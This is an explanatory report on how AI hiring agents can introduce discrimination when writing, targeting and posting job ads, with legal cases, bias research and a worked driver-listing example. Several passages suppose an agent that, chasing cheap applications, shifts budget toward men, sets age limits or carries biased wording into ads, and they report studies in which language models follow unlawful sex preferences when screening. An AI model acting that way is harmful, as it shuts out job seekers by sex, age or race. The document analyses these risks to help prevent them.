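# Discrimination risk when AI agents write, target and post job listings

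## How an AI agent turns a vacancy into an advertisement

For most of the twentieth century, a manager or personnel clerk wrote a job advertisement and chose a newspaper to print it, and anyone who bought the newspaper could read it. Online platforms such as Facebook, LinkedIn and Indeed show each job ad to only some of their users, based partly on the employer's instructions and partly on the platform's own predictions. AI systems have begun to take over the employer's share of this work. A hiring agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out recruiting steps, such as drafting, targeting, posting and budgeting, without a person ordering each one.

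Discrimination can enter at any of these steps, before anyone applies. Employment law in the United States, the European Union and many other places limits when employers may treat people differently because of protected characteristics such as sex, race, age or citizenship status. A woman who never sees an ad because of her sex loses her chance at the job much as a rejected applicant does, but she gets no rejection letter and has little reason to suspect discrimination.

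Suppose a parcel company needs 40 delivery drivers. Its operations manager tells a hiring agent to fill the jobs as cheaply as possible and spend no more than $2,000 on advertising, or $50 a hire. If the company hires one applicant in ten, it needs 400 applications at no more than $5 each, and the agent will try to lower that cost. Driver recruitment is a typical case of hiring in large numbers, which the research firm Gartner (2025) expected to go "AI-first" in 2026.

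### From the brief to the applications

The work starts with a brief, the employer's account of what the job is and whom it needs. Recruiters used to settle the requirements in conversation with the hiring manager, but an agent can now infer most of them. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, an agent for professional recruiters, turns job descriptions, postings and notes from that conversation into a set of qualifications, according to the recruiting newsletter ERE Weekly. Brandon Hall Group's *LinkedIn's Talent Solution* describes a workflow in which the recruiter need only supply a link to a job post. The system then suggests required and preferred qualifications, which the recruiter can refine. The parcel company's manager mentioned no qualifications, so unless someone specifies whether a driver needs two years' experience, a clean licence or fluent English, the agent's guess stands.

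The next step is to write the listing, the text that describes the vacancy. Managers and recruiters used to do this themselves. The job site Indeed now offers a free tool that generates a listing from just a job title and a location. Its hiring agent, Talent Scout, introduced in 2025, also recommends changes to a job's title, location, description, benefits and pay to improve the response. Pay and location are terms of the job, so an employer who accepts every recommendation lets the agent change the job itself as well as the wording of the listing.

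The next step is to choose the channels, meaning the sites and apps that will carry the ad. Recruiters or advertising agencies used to make this choice. With a tool such as adkit's *Ads MCP*, an agent can now build campaigns on Google, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Reddit and X from one chat window. (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2024 to give AI models a uniform way to operate outside software.) Each site has its own mix of users, so choosing a channel also means choosing an audience. If an agent finds cheap clicks on a video-game forum and moves the whole $2,000 budget there, it narrows the pool of applicants without changing any audience settings.

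The audience settings specify who may see the ad, such as adults within 25 miles of the depot. Staff or an agency used to enter them by hand in the platform's own software. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, opened its ad system to outside AI agents on April 29, 2026, beginning with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Agents could create and edit campaigns on Meta from launch, whereas Google and Amazon had launched their equivalents mainly for reading data (PPC Land, 2026). In July, Meta extended access to any developer with their own app. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) lists uses that include creating, editing and deleting campaigns and building "custom audiences", groups that an advertiser assembles from data such as a customer list. The instructions can be very short. One sample prompt in Meta's *Get started* (2026) asks only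 for a new traffic campaign in a given account. Employers have fewer audience options than other advertisers in several countries, where Meta restricts the settings for job ads.

Once the targeting is set, the platform, not the employer, decides which of the targeted people see the ad. The parcel company's settings might admit 300,000 people, but its $2,000 budget will reach only some of them. Each time a user opens the app, the platform's software picks one ad from the many that could fill the space, based on what each advertiser will pay and how likely that user is to respond. Suppose the agent targets all adults within 25 miles, half of them women. The software predicts that men will click on a driving job more often, and 80% of the people who see the ad turn out to be men. Checking only the company's settings would not reveal this skew.

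Media buyers, who purchase advertising space, used to reallocate the budget as results came in. Joveo's *What Is Agentic Recruiting?*, a page by a vendor of job-advertising software, describes agents that notice a hard-to-fill role and reallocate the advertising budget on their own, within goals and limits that people set. The data an agent needs to do this is also available on Meta. Levitan and Patel mention reports on spending and impressions (the number of times an ad appeared), broken down by age, gender and platform, and Meta's *Ads MCP Server* (2026) adds tests that compare two versions of an ad. An agent can use the gender breakdown to notice that few women see the ad. It can also use it to find that applications from men cost less, and shift the budget towards whatever attracts them, which is one way to carry out the instruction "as cheaply as possible".

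Meta's ad system gives agents a practical reason not to adjust campaigns constantly. According to PPC Land, a substantial change to budget, bidding, audience or creative (the text, image or video of the ad) can restart the "learning phase", the period in which the delivery system adjusts to a new campaign. The phase typically lasts until the campaign has recorded 50 of the events it aims for, such as clicks. An experienced media buyer therefore leaves a campaign alone for a while, but an agent needs instructions to do so.

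The last step is screening the applications, which recruiters used to read or at least skim. On Indeed, an employer can now mark a qualification as required, and the site automatically rejects applicants who lack it, although the employer can still look through the rejected applications. When LinkedIn announced Hiring Assistant 2 on October 1, 2026, it put the agent's median time to pre-screen a candidate at six minutes. Applications also affect the advertising, since the rest of the budget is likely to go to the ad that brought them in most cheaply. Where one agent runs the whole sequence, it can reject applicants over a requirement that it guessed at the briefing stage and no person considered.

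### How much the software does alone

Products sold as recruiting AI differ a good deal in what they do before a person steps in. The simplest, such as Indeed's listing generator, draft text for a person to edit and post. Others prepare a whole campaign and then wait. On X, for example, an agent can build a campaign from a single request in plain English, but every such campaign starts paused and spends nothing until someone or something activates it. Adkit likewise holds each change as a draft until the user approves it. An agent that acts alone doesn't stop for approval, and Joveo describes its kind of agent as working "with little or no step-by-step supervision".

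Whether an agent waits for approval or goes ahead depends more on the permissions the advertiser has set than on the technology, so the same agent, connected to the same Meta account, can do either. A pause is not much of a safeguard if the agent also has permission to end it.

Drafting aids are the best documented of these in practice. SHRM, an American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% worked in organizations whose HR function used AI, and 27% in organizations that used it for recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM also reported from the same survey that writing and optimizing job postings were among the most common uses, and House (2026), in *The Real Impact of AI in HR*, noted that seven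 of the ten leading uses of AI in HR were in recruiting.

Estimates based on the listings themselves are older and much lower. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) found that language models had modified the text of about 3–4% of LinkedIn vacancy postings, with the highest rates among recently founded companies. SHRM's survey measures something different, since it counts any organization that uses AI for some of its postings. The LinkedIn estimate also predates most of the products described above, so today's share is very probably higher.

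There is less data on the use of agents. LinkedIn reports that over 20,000 companies use its "agentic hiring solutions", but that figure covers a group of products, and LinkedIn's description of Hiring Assistant 2 mentions finding and assessing candidates, not buying ads. When Indeed presented Talent Scout in 2025, more than 1,000 employers had started to use it. Both figures are vendors' counts of customers. They don't measure how many listings or campaigns an agent handled, or how often a person approved the result. When Hiring Assistant launched, LinkedIn stressed that the recruiter had the final say on which candidates to contact, according to the trade publication Reworked.

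The use of AI for advertising is the least certain part. SHRM lists "job ad programming", presumably the automated placing of job ads, among the routine tasks for which HR departments use AI, but it gives no share for that task and does not separate supervised from unsupervised use. Its survey closed four months before Meta let outside agents into its ad system, so it could not have captured that change, which matters most here. None of these figures measures how many employers hand over the whole sequence, as the parcel company does.

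In October 2026 the hiring-software firm Humanly, whose products chat with, screen and interview applicants, bought CareerArc, which makes software for recruiting through social media. One vendor now offers both job advertising and applicant screening. Stan (2026), in *Humanly acquires CareerArc, adding recruitment marketing to its AI hiring tools*, reports that Humanly has more than 120 customers, including Microsoft and Domino's. However, Stan also cites a survey by the recruitment firm Morgan McKinley in which more than half of UK employers did not use AI to hire, compared with 36% across seven markets.

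### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two forms of discrimination, and both can occur in an advertising campaign. Disparate treatment, which European law calls direct discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. If the parcel company's agent learns that men click more often and sets the ad to run for men only, that is disparate treatment because the setting sorts people by sex. This is true even though the agent's reason was the price of a click, and even if no one at the company dislikes women.

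Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in Europe, occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. Suppose the agent fills a gap in the brief by writing that drivers must be able to lift 100 pounds, though the company's heaviest parcel weighs 40. The rule applies to everyone, but fewer women than men can meet it, and the work does not require it. If the parcels did weigh 100 pounds, the company could defend the rule as necessary for the job. Even then, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, a challenger could win by showing that the employer refused to adopt another practice that would serve its purpose with less harm, such as sending drivers out in pairs.

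Targeting, delivery and wording can each raise either problem. An audience setting that looks neutral, such as a list of postcodes, can still shut out most of one ethnic group. A delivery system that uses a person's sex to predict interest in a driving job may be treating people differently because of sex. In the wording of a listing, "young drivers wanted" explicitly selects applicants by age, while the lifting rule disadvantages women without mentioning them.

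## Writing the listing and checking its words

The listing is the one part of a recruiting campaign that outsiders can read in full. Anyone can see the words "young drivers wanted" without access to the parcel company's ad account, so a discriminatory phrase is easier to prove than a skewed audience. An employer can also catch it more easily, provided a person or a program checks the text before it is published.

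Some wording is unlawful because of the preference it states, and employers have to remove it even if it deters nobody. Other wording states no preference but may still lead women or older people to pass over the job. How much effort an employer should put into changing lawful but discouraging wording depends on how strongly it affects applications, and researchers disagree about that.

### What a job notice may not state

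Section 704(b) of Title VII bars an employer from publishing a job notice that indicates a preference based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, or from causing anyone else to publish one. Publishing such a notice violates the law even if the employer never rejects anyone. Title VII applies to employers with at least 15 workers.

The section has one exception, for a "bona fide occupational qualification", a trait reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. It covers religion, sex and national origin, but never race or color. Courts read it narrowly. In 1981 a federal court in Texas rejected Southwest Airlines' argument that its marketing required female flight attendants. In 1977, however, the Supreme Court let Alabama reserve some guard jobs in its male maximum-security prisons for men because of the violence there. A parcel company has no comparable reason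 to ask for male drivers.

Section 4(e) of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act contains a similar ban for age. The act protects people aged 40 and over and applies to employers with at least 20 workers. Regulations from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces both statutes, list "young", "recent college graduate", "boy" and "girl" as examples of unlawful terms. Employers may state a preference for older people, so "retirees welcome" is lawful. A minimum age of 21 for drivers is also lawful under the act, since it excludes nobody the act protects, though some states protect younger workers too.

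A different law, the Immigration and Nationality Act (8 U.S.C. 1324b), bars employers with four or more workers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire. It protects US citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. An ad for a van driver that is open only to holders of temporary work visas excludes protected people. So does one marked "US citizens only", since refugees can also lawfully do the job. In one group of cases, the Justice Department collected $832,944 from 16 employers that had excluded non-citizens in ads on a college recruiting platform. One employer had posted as many as 74 such ads.

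An employer may limit a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. It may also prefer a citizen to an equally qualified non-citizen, but that exception applies only when choosing between two actual candidates and does not permit a "citizens only" line in an ad.

Section 1324b has no separate clause on advertising. On August 12, 2026, a Justice Department administrative law judge dismissed a complaint by the group US Tech Workers about Boston Consulting Group's part in a Chicago jobs board for holders of the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled professionals. The judge held that a discriminatory ad is evidence in a case about recruitment, rejection or dismissal but not a violation in its own right, according to the Indian news agency IANS's *H-1B job ads not inherently discriminatory, US Justice Department upholds ruling* (2026). Thirteen House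 Republicans asked the attorney general to review the decision, but the 60-day period for doing so ran out in October. The department told Breitbart News that the decision was consistent with precedent.

Printing "H-1B only" in a listing is still risky after the ruling. According to Mondaq's *EEOC Puts Employers on Notice*, the EEOC considers such a line a breach of Title VII's separate ban on discriminatory advertising, because a preference for visa holders can amount to a preference by national origin. An employer could contest that, since the Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) that Title VII does not forbid discrimination by citizenship as such. But the Court also said that a citizenship rule is unlawful if it has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. European law is stricter about public statements. In the *Feryn* case (2008), the EU's Court of Justice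 found direct discrimination when a Belgian employer announced that it would not hire "immigrants", even though no rejected applicant had come forward.

### The Elegant, Compunnel and Arthur Grand settlements

The best-known case of an AI tool writing an unlawful ad involved Elegant Enterprise-Wide Solutions, a small IT services company in Virginia. Its ads limited jobs to people with H-1B, OPT or H-4 status, which shut out US citizens and permanent residents. OPT allows international students to work in their field of study, and H-4 is for the spouses and children of H-1B holders and similar workers. The company's settlement with the Justice Department became public on February 25, 2026, as Boleman reported in *Justice Department settles with Va. company accused of excluding U.S. workers* (2026).

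The official documents indicate that the company, rather than software acting on its own, posted the advertisements. The Justice Department's announcement, *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement with a Company that Used AI-Generated Advertisements* (2026), attributes the text to an AI tool and the posting to the company. The department's *Settlement Agreement* with Elegant does not mention AI or any type of visa. It records that the department accepted a complaint on December 1, 2025, opened an investigation the next day, and found reasonable cause to believe that the company "posted discriminatory advertisements".

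Elegant agreed to pay a penalty of $9,460 and accept three years of monitoring. It must also train everyone who drafts or approves job ads, and submit changes to its anti-discrimination policies for approval. Neither document explains how the visa restriction got into the text. An employee may have typed it into the prompt, or the tool may have picked it up from older ads. A filter on the prompt would stop the restriction only in the first case.

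Announcing the settlement, Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon promised enforcement "no matter who — or what — drafts a job advertisement". The law firm Duane Morris concludes that an employer may be liable whether or not it intended what the tool wrote. The August ruling weakens the case as a precedent, because Elegant settled a finding about its ads alone and the judge later held that an ad alone is not enough. A company in the same position today would have a defense that Elegant gave up by settling.

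Compunnel Software Group, a New Jersey company that settled in April 2026, would have had more trouble using that defense. One of its recruiters told a US citizen by email that the company wanted "only" holders of certain temporary visas for a job, and Compunnel then refused to consider the applicant. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with Compunnel, at least ten other recruiters had placed similar limits in more than 53 other ads. The company admitted no liability but agreed to pay a $255,420 penalty and $58,000 in back pay to the rejected applicant. The applicant was a candidate for a Python developer job, according to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement with Company that Discouraged U.S. Workers*.

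Elegant's penalty was exactly twice $4,730, and Compunnel's was exactly 54 times that amount. The agreements do not explain the sums, but they are consistent with the department's statement that it obtains a penalty for each violation. At the same rate, an agent that copied one unlawful line into 200 listings would cost its employer $946,000. At least ten recruiters produced Compunnel's 50-odd ads, whereas an agent working from one bad template could produce as many in minutes.

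The third case involved an even cruder ad and no AI. In March 2023 Arthur Grand Technologies, another Virginia IT firm, sought "only US Born Citizens [white]" for a job in Dallas, in an ad that also included the note "Don't share with candidates". According to the Justice Department, a recruiter at the company's Indian subsidiary posted it on Indeed. The company blamed a "disgruntled recruiter" who wanted to embarrass it (Insurance Journal, 2024), but still paid a $7,500 penalty and a total of $31,000 to 31 people who had complained (Michigan Public, 2024). The bracketed words look like an internal instruction that someone pasted into the public text. An agent can easily make the same mistake if it drafts from a manager's private notes.

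### Wording that is lawful but may deter people

Much of the advice on inclusive job ads goes back to *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, a 2011 paper by the psychologists Gaucher, Friesen and Kay. They listed words that people associate with men, such as "competitive", "dominant" and "leader", and with women, such as "support" and "interpersonal", and counted them in about 4,000 real ads. In one sample of 493 ads, masculine words made up about 1% of the text for male-dominated occupations and about 0.6% for female-dominated ones, a difference of roughly one word in a 250-word ad. Feminine words were about equally common in both.

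In their experiments, fewer than 300 students in all read ads for the same jobs in masculine or feminine wording. Women found the masculine versions less appealing because they expected not to belong there, not because they doubted their skills. The students only rated the ads, and most were not looking for those jobs, so the experiments could not show how many women would have declined to apply.

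Castilla and Rho (2023) studied this question in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, using records from an online recruiting platform and a field experiment that varied the wording of postings. The wording made too little difference to the mix of applicants to matter in practice. This is a better guide for an employer than the laboratory studies because it measured what real job seekers did. Job seekers also see the title, pay, hours and location, while students in a laboratory have little but the wording to go on. For the parcel company, swapping "competitive" for "supportive" is unlikely to bring in many more women while the word "driver" and the shift times stay the same.

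The evidence on age is stronger. *Does Ageist Language in Job Ads Predict Age Discrimination in Hiring?* (Burn, Button and colleagues, 2022) reused an earlier experiment that sent employers over 40,000 made-up applications from people of different ages. The paper measured how close the phrases in each employer's ad came in meaning to common stereotypes about older workers' health, personality and skills. Employers whose ads came closer to those stereotypes sometimes called back fewer older applicants. This pattern appeared for all three kinds of stereotype among men, but only for personality among women. The wording was therefore partly a sign of which employers were likely to discriminate.

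*Help Really Wanted?* (2022), a companion study by Burn, Firoozi and colleagues, tested whether such wording also keeps older people from applying. The researchers posted their own ads for administrative, retail and security jobs, and randomly varied whether the ads contained stereotyped phrases taken from real listings. The phrases did not mention age, but applicants to the ads with these phrases were younger on average, and a smaller share were over 40. The researchers estimated that deterring older applicants in this way could reduce their hiring about as much as direct discrimination by employers does.

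So subtle wording seems to matter a lot for age and very little for sex. The studies tested different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Gendered words mostly set a tone, and a reader can ignore "dynamic leader". Age stereotypes often appear as requirements, such as being good with new technology or physically fit, and a 58-year-old may reasonably conclude that the employer wants someone else. If that explanation is right, an employer gets more from cutting doubtful requirements than from balancing masculine and feminine words. No study has tested the explanation directly, and the age experiment covered only three kinds of job, none of them driving.

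### What language models add

Language models learned to write job ads from existing ones, so they might be expected to reproduce the same biases. *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter!* (Borchers et al., 2022) tested this by comparing job ads written by OpenAI's GPT-3 with real ones. Asking the model for more inclusive text made no significant difference, but training it further on real ads selected for low bias did help. GPT-3 is many generations old, so the amount of bias in its ads reveals little about today's models. The failure of the simple instruction is still a concern, because most employers have no other remedy and newer models have shown the same weakness in a related task.

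Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score 60 résumés in Japanese, changing only the candidate's name. Applicants with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, although the difference was not significant for one model. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference overall, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. The experiment tested scoring candidates, not writing ads, but it suggests that removing a problem from the text works better than asking a model to ignore it.

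A listing's wording also matters after people apply if a model uses the listing to choose among them. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) took 332,044 English-language ads from an Indian government job portal. For each ad, they asked small open models to pick one of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", for an interview. The share of picks that went to the woman ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Google's Gemma. Meta's Llama 3.1 came closest to an even split, at 41%.

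Since the two candidates were identical, any difference in a model's choices between ads had to come from the ads. For Llama 3.1, an ad's individual words explained nearly half of the variation in how likely the model was to choose the woman. It leaned towards women when an ad mentioned empathy, imagination, typing or flexible hours, and towards men when it mentioned supervision, advanced coding, frequent travel or night shifts. These are correlations across real ads, so they partly reflect the kind of job. An experiment that changed one word at a time would separate the effect of the words from that of the job. Even after the researchers adjusted each model to pick women half the time, most models still tended to pick women for lower-paid jobs. The pay gap was about 9% for Llama 3.1 and more than half for Ministral.

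About 2% of the ads openly stated a preference for men or women, which many countries prohibit, and the models mostly followed that preference. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 100% when perfect, ranged from 55% to 92% depending on the model. An unlawful preference that slips into a listing can therefore discourage readers, and an agent that later screens applicants against the listing may also enforce it. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested small models from 2024, and stronger models may well refuse more often, but an employer should not rely on the model to refuse.

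Most models favored men in one of the two studies and women in the other. The tasks were different, with one forcing a choice from the text of the ad and the other scoring full résumés. Hoffstedde and colleagues also cite research by Sivakaminathan and Musi, who found that ads in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill and that ChatGPT carried this framing into its screening of résumés. An employer therefore can't assume it knows which way a model will be biased and correct for it in advance.

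### How bad wording gets into an agent's draft

The most direct way for discriminatory wording to get into a listing is for the agent to copy it from past ones. Giving a hiring agent the company's past listings is a sensible way to teach it the house style and usual terms, but it will learn the usual faults as well. The firms in the settlements above all supplied IT staff, a trade in which recruiters often put visa categories in their ads. An agent given a few hundred of those ads as examples could reasonably treat "H-1B, OPT, H-4" as a standard field, like location or pay.

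Requirements grow in much the same way. Employers have long asked for more qualifications than their own staff have. Fuller, Raman and colleagues (2017) found in *Dismissed by Degrees* that 67% of US ads for production supervisors in 2015 asked for a college degree, while only 16% of the people doing that job had one. A model trained on such ads will tend to treat a degree as normal for the job. The format also encourages extra requirements, because listings usually have a qualifications section, and a model asked for a complete listing will fill it even if the manager named no qualifications.

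Biased wording can also come from the manager's instructions. A manager may tell the agent that the depot is "a young crew" and that "the guys lift a lot". These remarks are harmless as a description of the depot, but the agent may carry them into the tone of the ad, or even turn them into criteria for applicants. Later edits can also add biased wording to a clean first draft. If a version with "join our young team" attracts more clicks, an agent trying to lower the cost per application has a reason to keep it.

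### A check before posting

The order of the checks matters, because they differ in how much judgment they need. The first looks for unlawful preferences and works best as a fixed rule outside the model that wrote the text. The second asks whether the job needs each requirement. The last deals with tone. Suppose the parcel company's agent produces this draft:

> Delivery drivers wanted! Join our young, hungry team. We need guys who can dominate a route. US citizens only. Native English speakers with a high-school diploma and two years' courier experience. Clean licence. Must lift 100 lb. Digital natives preferred.

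Software can start by checking the draft against a list of terms for sex, race, religion, age, nationality, citizenship and visas. Here it should stop the draft at "young", "guys", "US citizens only" and "native". A list alone will miss paraphrases, such as "fits in with a student crowd", and it will flag harmless phrases, such as "experience with young children". A second model can look for what the list misses. It should be able to add objections but not dismiss those from the list, because otherwise it could override a rule that is meant to be fixed.

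The Compunnel agreement has a good rule for exceptions. If a client wants a citizenship requirement, Compunnel must get a written citation of the law that requires it. For a government contract, it needs the agency's name, the contract's identifying name or number, and a direct quotation with the page. Compunnel must then check the source itself and keep the proof. An agent can apply the same rule by deleting any "citizens only" line unless a person has supplied the citation and someone has confirmed it. The parcel company might have such a citation if it delivered to a military base whose contract required citizens. An agent should never accept a citation that it found or wrote itself.

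To judge whether a requirement is job-related, the checker asks who requested it, which task needs it, and whether a milder rule would do. The last two questions follow the law on disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a high-school diploma requirement that the employer could not connect to job performance. Census figures showed that 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina, where the plant was, had finished high school. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the same decision that allowed the male-only guard posts, the Court rejected minimum height and weight rules that would have excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. Alabama said that guards needed strength, but it had not tested anyone's strength.

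The manager's brief mentioned neither a diploma nor experience, so the listing should drop both requirements unless the manager can give a reason for them. The heaviest parcel weighs 40 pounds, so the lifting requirement should be 40 pounds. A van driver needs a licence, but a "clean" one could mean no points ever or no suspension last year. In much of the United States, police stop Black drivers more often than white drivers, so a strict reading could exclude more Black applicants for reasons unrelated to how they drive. The company should ask its insurer for the actual rule and put that in the listing.

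| Phrase in the draft | Which check catches it | What to write instead |
|---|---|---|
| "young", "guys" | Unlawful preference (age, sex) | Nothing, or "people" |
| "US citizens only" | Unlawful preference (citizenship) | "Anyone authorized to work in the United States" |
| "Native English speakers" | Unlawful preference (national origin) | The English that the route requires |
| "Digital natives preferred" | Age stereotype that stands in for a skill | "You will use a handheld scanner" |
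| Diploma, two years' experience | Job-relatedness | Nothing, unless the manager gives a reason |
| "Must lift 100 lb" | Job-relatedness | The real weight, 40 lb |
| "Clean licence" | Job-relatedness | The insurer's rule |
| "hungry", "dominate" | Tone | Plain description of the work |

Tone comes last because the evidence for its effect is weakest, at least where sex is concerned. "Dominate a route" is worth changing because it takes a second and carries no information, but it would not justify holding up the ad. "Digital natives" deserves more attention. It is not among the EEOC's examples, yet it is close to a synonym for "young", and it is the sort of age-stereotyped phrase that discouraged older applicants in the experiment by Burn, Firoozi and colleagues. After the checks, and once the manager has supplied the pay and hours that the draft left out, the listing might read:

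> We are hiring delivery drivers at $22 an hour, 7 a.m. to 4 p.m. You will drive a van on a local route, deliver parcels of up to 40 lb and use a handheld scanner. We provide paid training. You need a valid driver's licence with no suspension in the past three years, and enough English to read addresses and talk to customers. Anyone authorized to work in the United States may apply.

The new version states the hours and the weight plainly because applicants need these facts about the job, even though both may put some people off. If the same agent will also screen applicants, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's results are a reason to remove names and other signs of sex from applications before it compares them with the listing.

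If an agent keeps editing a listing after the first draft, the same checks have to run on every later change, including the shortened text in the paid ad, the job title and any variant the agent creates for a test. The trade site HRMorning's *AI Job Postings, Real Consequences* also recommends regular audits with sample postings. An employer could audit an agent by giving it a brief with a planted fault, such as a manager's wish for "a young guy", and checking whether the phrase reaches the final text. The employer should keep each version together with the brief behind it. In Elegant's case, such a record would have shown whether the visa restriction came from a person or from the tool.

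## Choosing who may see the advertisement

Readers can see a listing's wording, but only the advertiser and the platform can see its full targeting settings, which are the advertiser's choices about who may see the ad. If the parcel company's agent limits the ad to men aged 21 to 45, the women and older people it excludes see nothing that could prompt them to complain.

### What each setting can exclude

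On Meta, a campaign contains one or more ad sets, and the agent sets the targeting for each ad set in a few short fields. According to Meta's *Basic Targeting*, `"genders": [1]` limits an ad to men and `[2]` limits it to women, while `age_min` and `age_max` set the age range. If the agent leaves these fields out, the ad targets both sexes and everyone aged 18 or over. Some of Meta's sample requests limit the audience to men aged 20 to 24, and a language model that learns the format from those samples could also copy the limits.

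Sex and age limits exclude people directly. Other settings can exclude them through a proxy, a neutral-looking attribute that stands in for a protected characteristic. The location fields let an agent pick a state, a city, up to 50,000 postcodes or a circle of 0.63 to 50 miles around an address, and also exclude areas. In a segregated city, the choice of postcodes often determines the racial makeup of the audience. Suppose the parcel company's cheapest applications come from six postcodes east of the river, and the agent drops the mostly Black postcodes to the west. The agent has then shut out most of the city's Black drivers without using any information about race.

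The platform infers people's interests from the Pages they like and what they do online. *Facebook Is Letting Job Advertisers Target Only Men*, a 2018 report by the investigative news organization ProPublica, includes two ads for truck drivers. NTB Trucking aimed its ad at men aged 21 and over near Jackson, Michigan, who were interested in college football. Schneider aimed its ad at men aged 25 to 64 who were interested in the military. If the ads had been open to both sexes, their audiences would probably still have been mostly men, because most people with those interests are men.

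An agent can also build a custom audience from a list of email addresses or phone numbers. The company supplies the list, Meta matches it to accounts, and the agent can show the ad only to those people or to everyone except them. Advertising driving jobs to last year's applicants is sensible because they have already shown interest, but if 90% of them were men, 90% of the new audience will be too.

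To build a lookalike audience, the platform finds other users who resemble the people on a list the advertiser uploads. An employer that uploads its staff list therefore gets an audience much like its current workforce.

The choice of platform also shapes the audience, though it appears in no targeting menu. In 2017 a Minnesota hospital recruiter told ProPublica that nurses, most of them women, were less likely to use LinkedIn than Facebook. Millions of hourly workers had never visited LinkedIn, and some had no résumé to put there. A parcel company that advertised only on LinkedIn would miss many people who could drive a van. The same problem arises within Meta, where an agent can run an ad only on Instagram, whose users are younger on average than Facebook's.

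### How the restrictions came about

In late 2016 ProPublica showed that advertisers on Facebook could exclude people by race. Nextgov's *Facebook Does Have to Respect Civil-Rights Legislation, After All* (2019) describes a drop-down box that read "EXCLUDE African Americans". Housing-rights advocates objected first, but employers could use the same tools.

A year later ProPublica and The New York Times found dozens of large employers limiting job ads by age. Verizon had shown ads for financial analysts to people aged 25 to 36, UPS had shown ads for part-time package handlers to people aged 18 to 24, and Amazon had shown ads for some warehouse jobs to people aged 18 to 50. Amazon corrected its ads. Target, State Farm and UPS replied that their wider recruitment reached people of all ages. Other companies compared the practice to advertising in a magazine for teenagers or retirees, but anyone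 can buy such a magazine, while people outside an ad's age range were not shown the ad.

Goldman Sachs capped an ad for entry-level analysts at age 64. It explained that it did so because about a quarter of the people who clicked on its untargeted ads were 65 or older, and almost none of them applied. A hiring agent trying to get applications at the lowest cost could easily decide on its own to set an age limit if it had the same figures.

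ProPublica reported in 2018 that 15 employers had shown job ads to only one sex over the previous year. Of 91 ads for Uber drivers, 87 targeted men and one targeted women. Some employers had done it by accident. HealthWest, a community health center in Idaho, normally marketed its services to women, and its outreach director suspected that Facebook had filled in the usual audience when a colleague advertised for nurses. The city of Omaha showed an ad for a civil-rights investigator only to women, which its human resources director called an oversight. An agent that copies the settings of an earlier campaign can repeat HealthWest's mistake for every vacancy.

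These reports led to complaints and lawsuits. In March 2019 Facebook settled five cases that civil rights groups, a labor union and individuals had brought since November 2016. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented some of the complainants, sets out the terms in its *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019). Facebook agreed to build a separate system for housing, employment and credit ads, with no targeting by age, sex or postcode and a minimum targeting radius of 15 miles. It also agreed to block attempts to create these ads elsewhere and send the advertisers to the restricted system.

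In July 2019 the EEOC found "reasonable cause" to believe that seven employers had broken federal law through ads from 2018 or earlier. According to the ACLU's *In Historic Decision on Digital Bias, EEOC Finds Employers Violated Federal Law*, Nebraska Furniture Mart, Renewal by Andersen and Sandhills Publishing had excluded both women and older workers, while Capital One, Edward Jones, Enterprise Holdings and Drive Time Auto had excluded older workers. The union and several workers had filed charges against 66 employers, so most cases were still open.

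A finding of reasonable cause is the agency's conclusion after an investigation, not a court judgment, and the agency then invites the employer to settle. Edward Jones told ProPublica that it strongly disagreed. The findings still matter to anyone running an agent, because the EEOC objected to the act of "limiting the audience" even though the employers had used filters that Facebook offered to every advertiser.

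### The audit of Special Ad Audiences

After the 2019 settlement, Facebook built a modified version of lookalike audiences for job ads, called Special Ad Audiences, whose software could not use age, sex, postcode, religious views or several other profile fields. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether this removed the bias.

To test for skew by sex, the researchers took lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, each with a known share of men. They used every list to create a lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience, each covering 1% of US users, and showed both the same bland ad for Google Search. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad in the lookalike audience and 91.2% in the Special Ad audience. When it contained only men, men made up over 99% and over 95%, respectively.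 The results for age were similar, with a list of 18- to 24-year-olds producing viewers who averaged about 22 years old under either tool.

The new tool could favor one sex without data on anyone's sex, because men and women differ in much of what they do online. If software searches for users who behave like the people on a list of men, it will find mostly men.

Facebook didn't report the race of viewers, so the researchers inferred it from North Carolina voter records. They compared Facebook's estimates of audience size with and without large groups of Black and white voters. The Special Ad audience made from a list of Black voters included about 62% of the large Black group and 12% of the white one. The audience made from a list of white voters included about 36% of the white group and 10% of the Black one. Twenty repeats with new lists gave the same pattern. The method covers only people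 the researchers could match to voter records, a small part of each audience, so the evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on sex and age.

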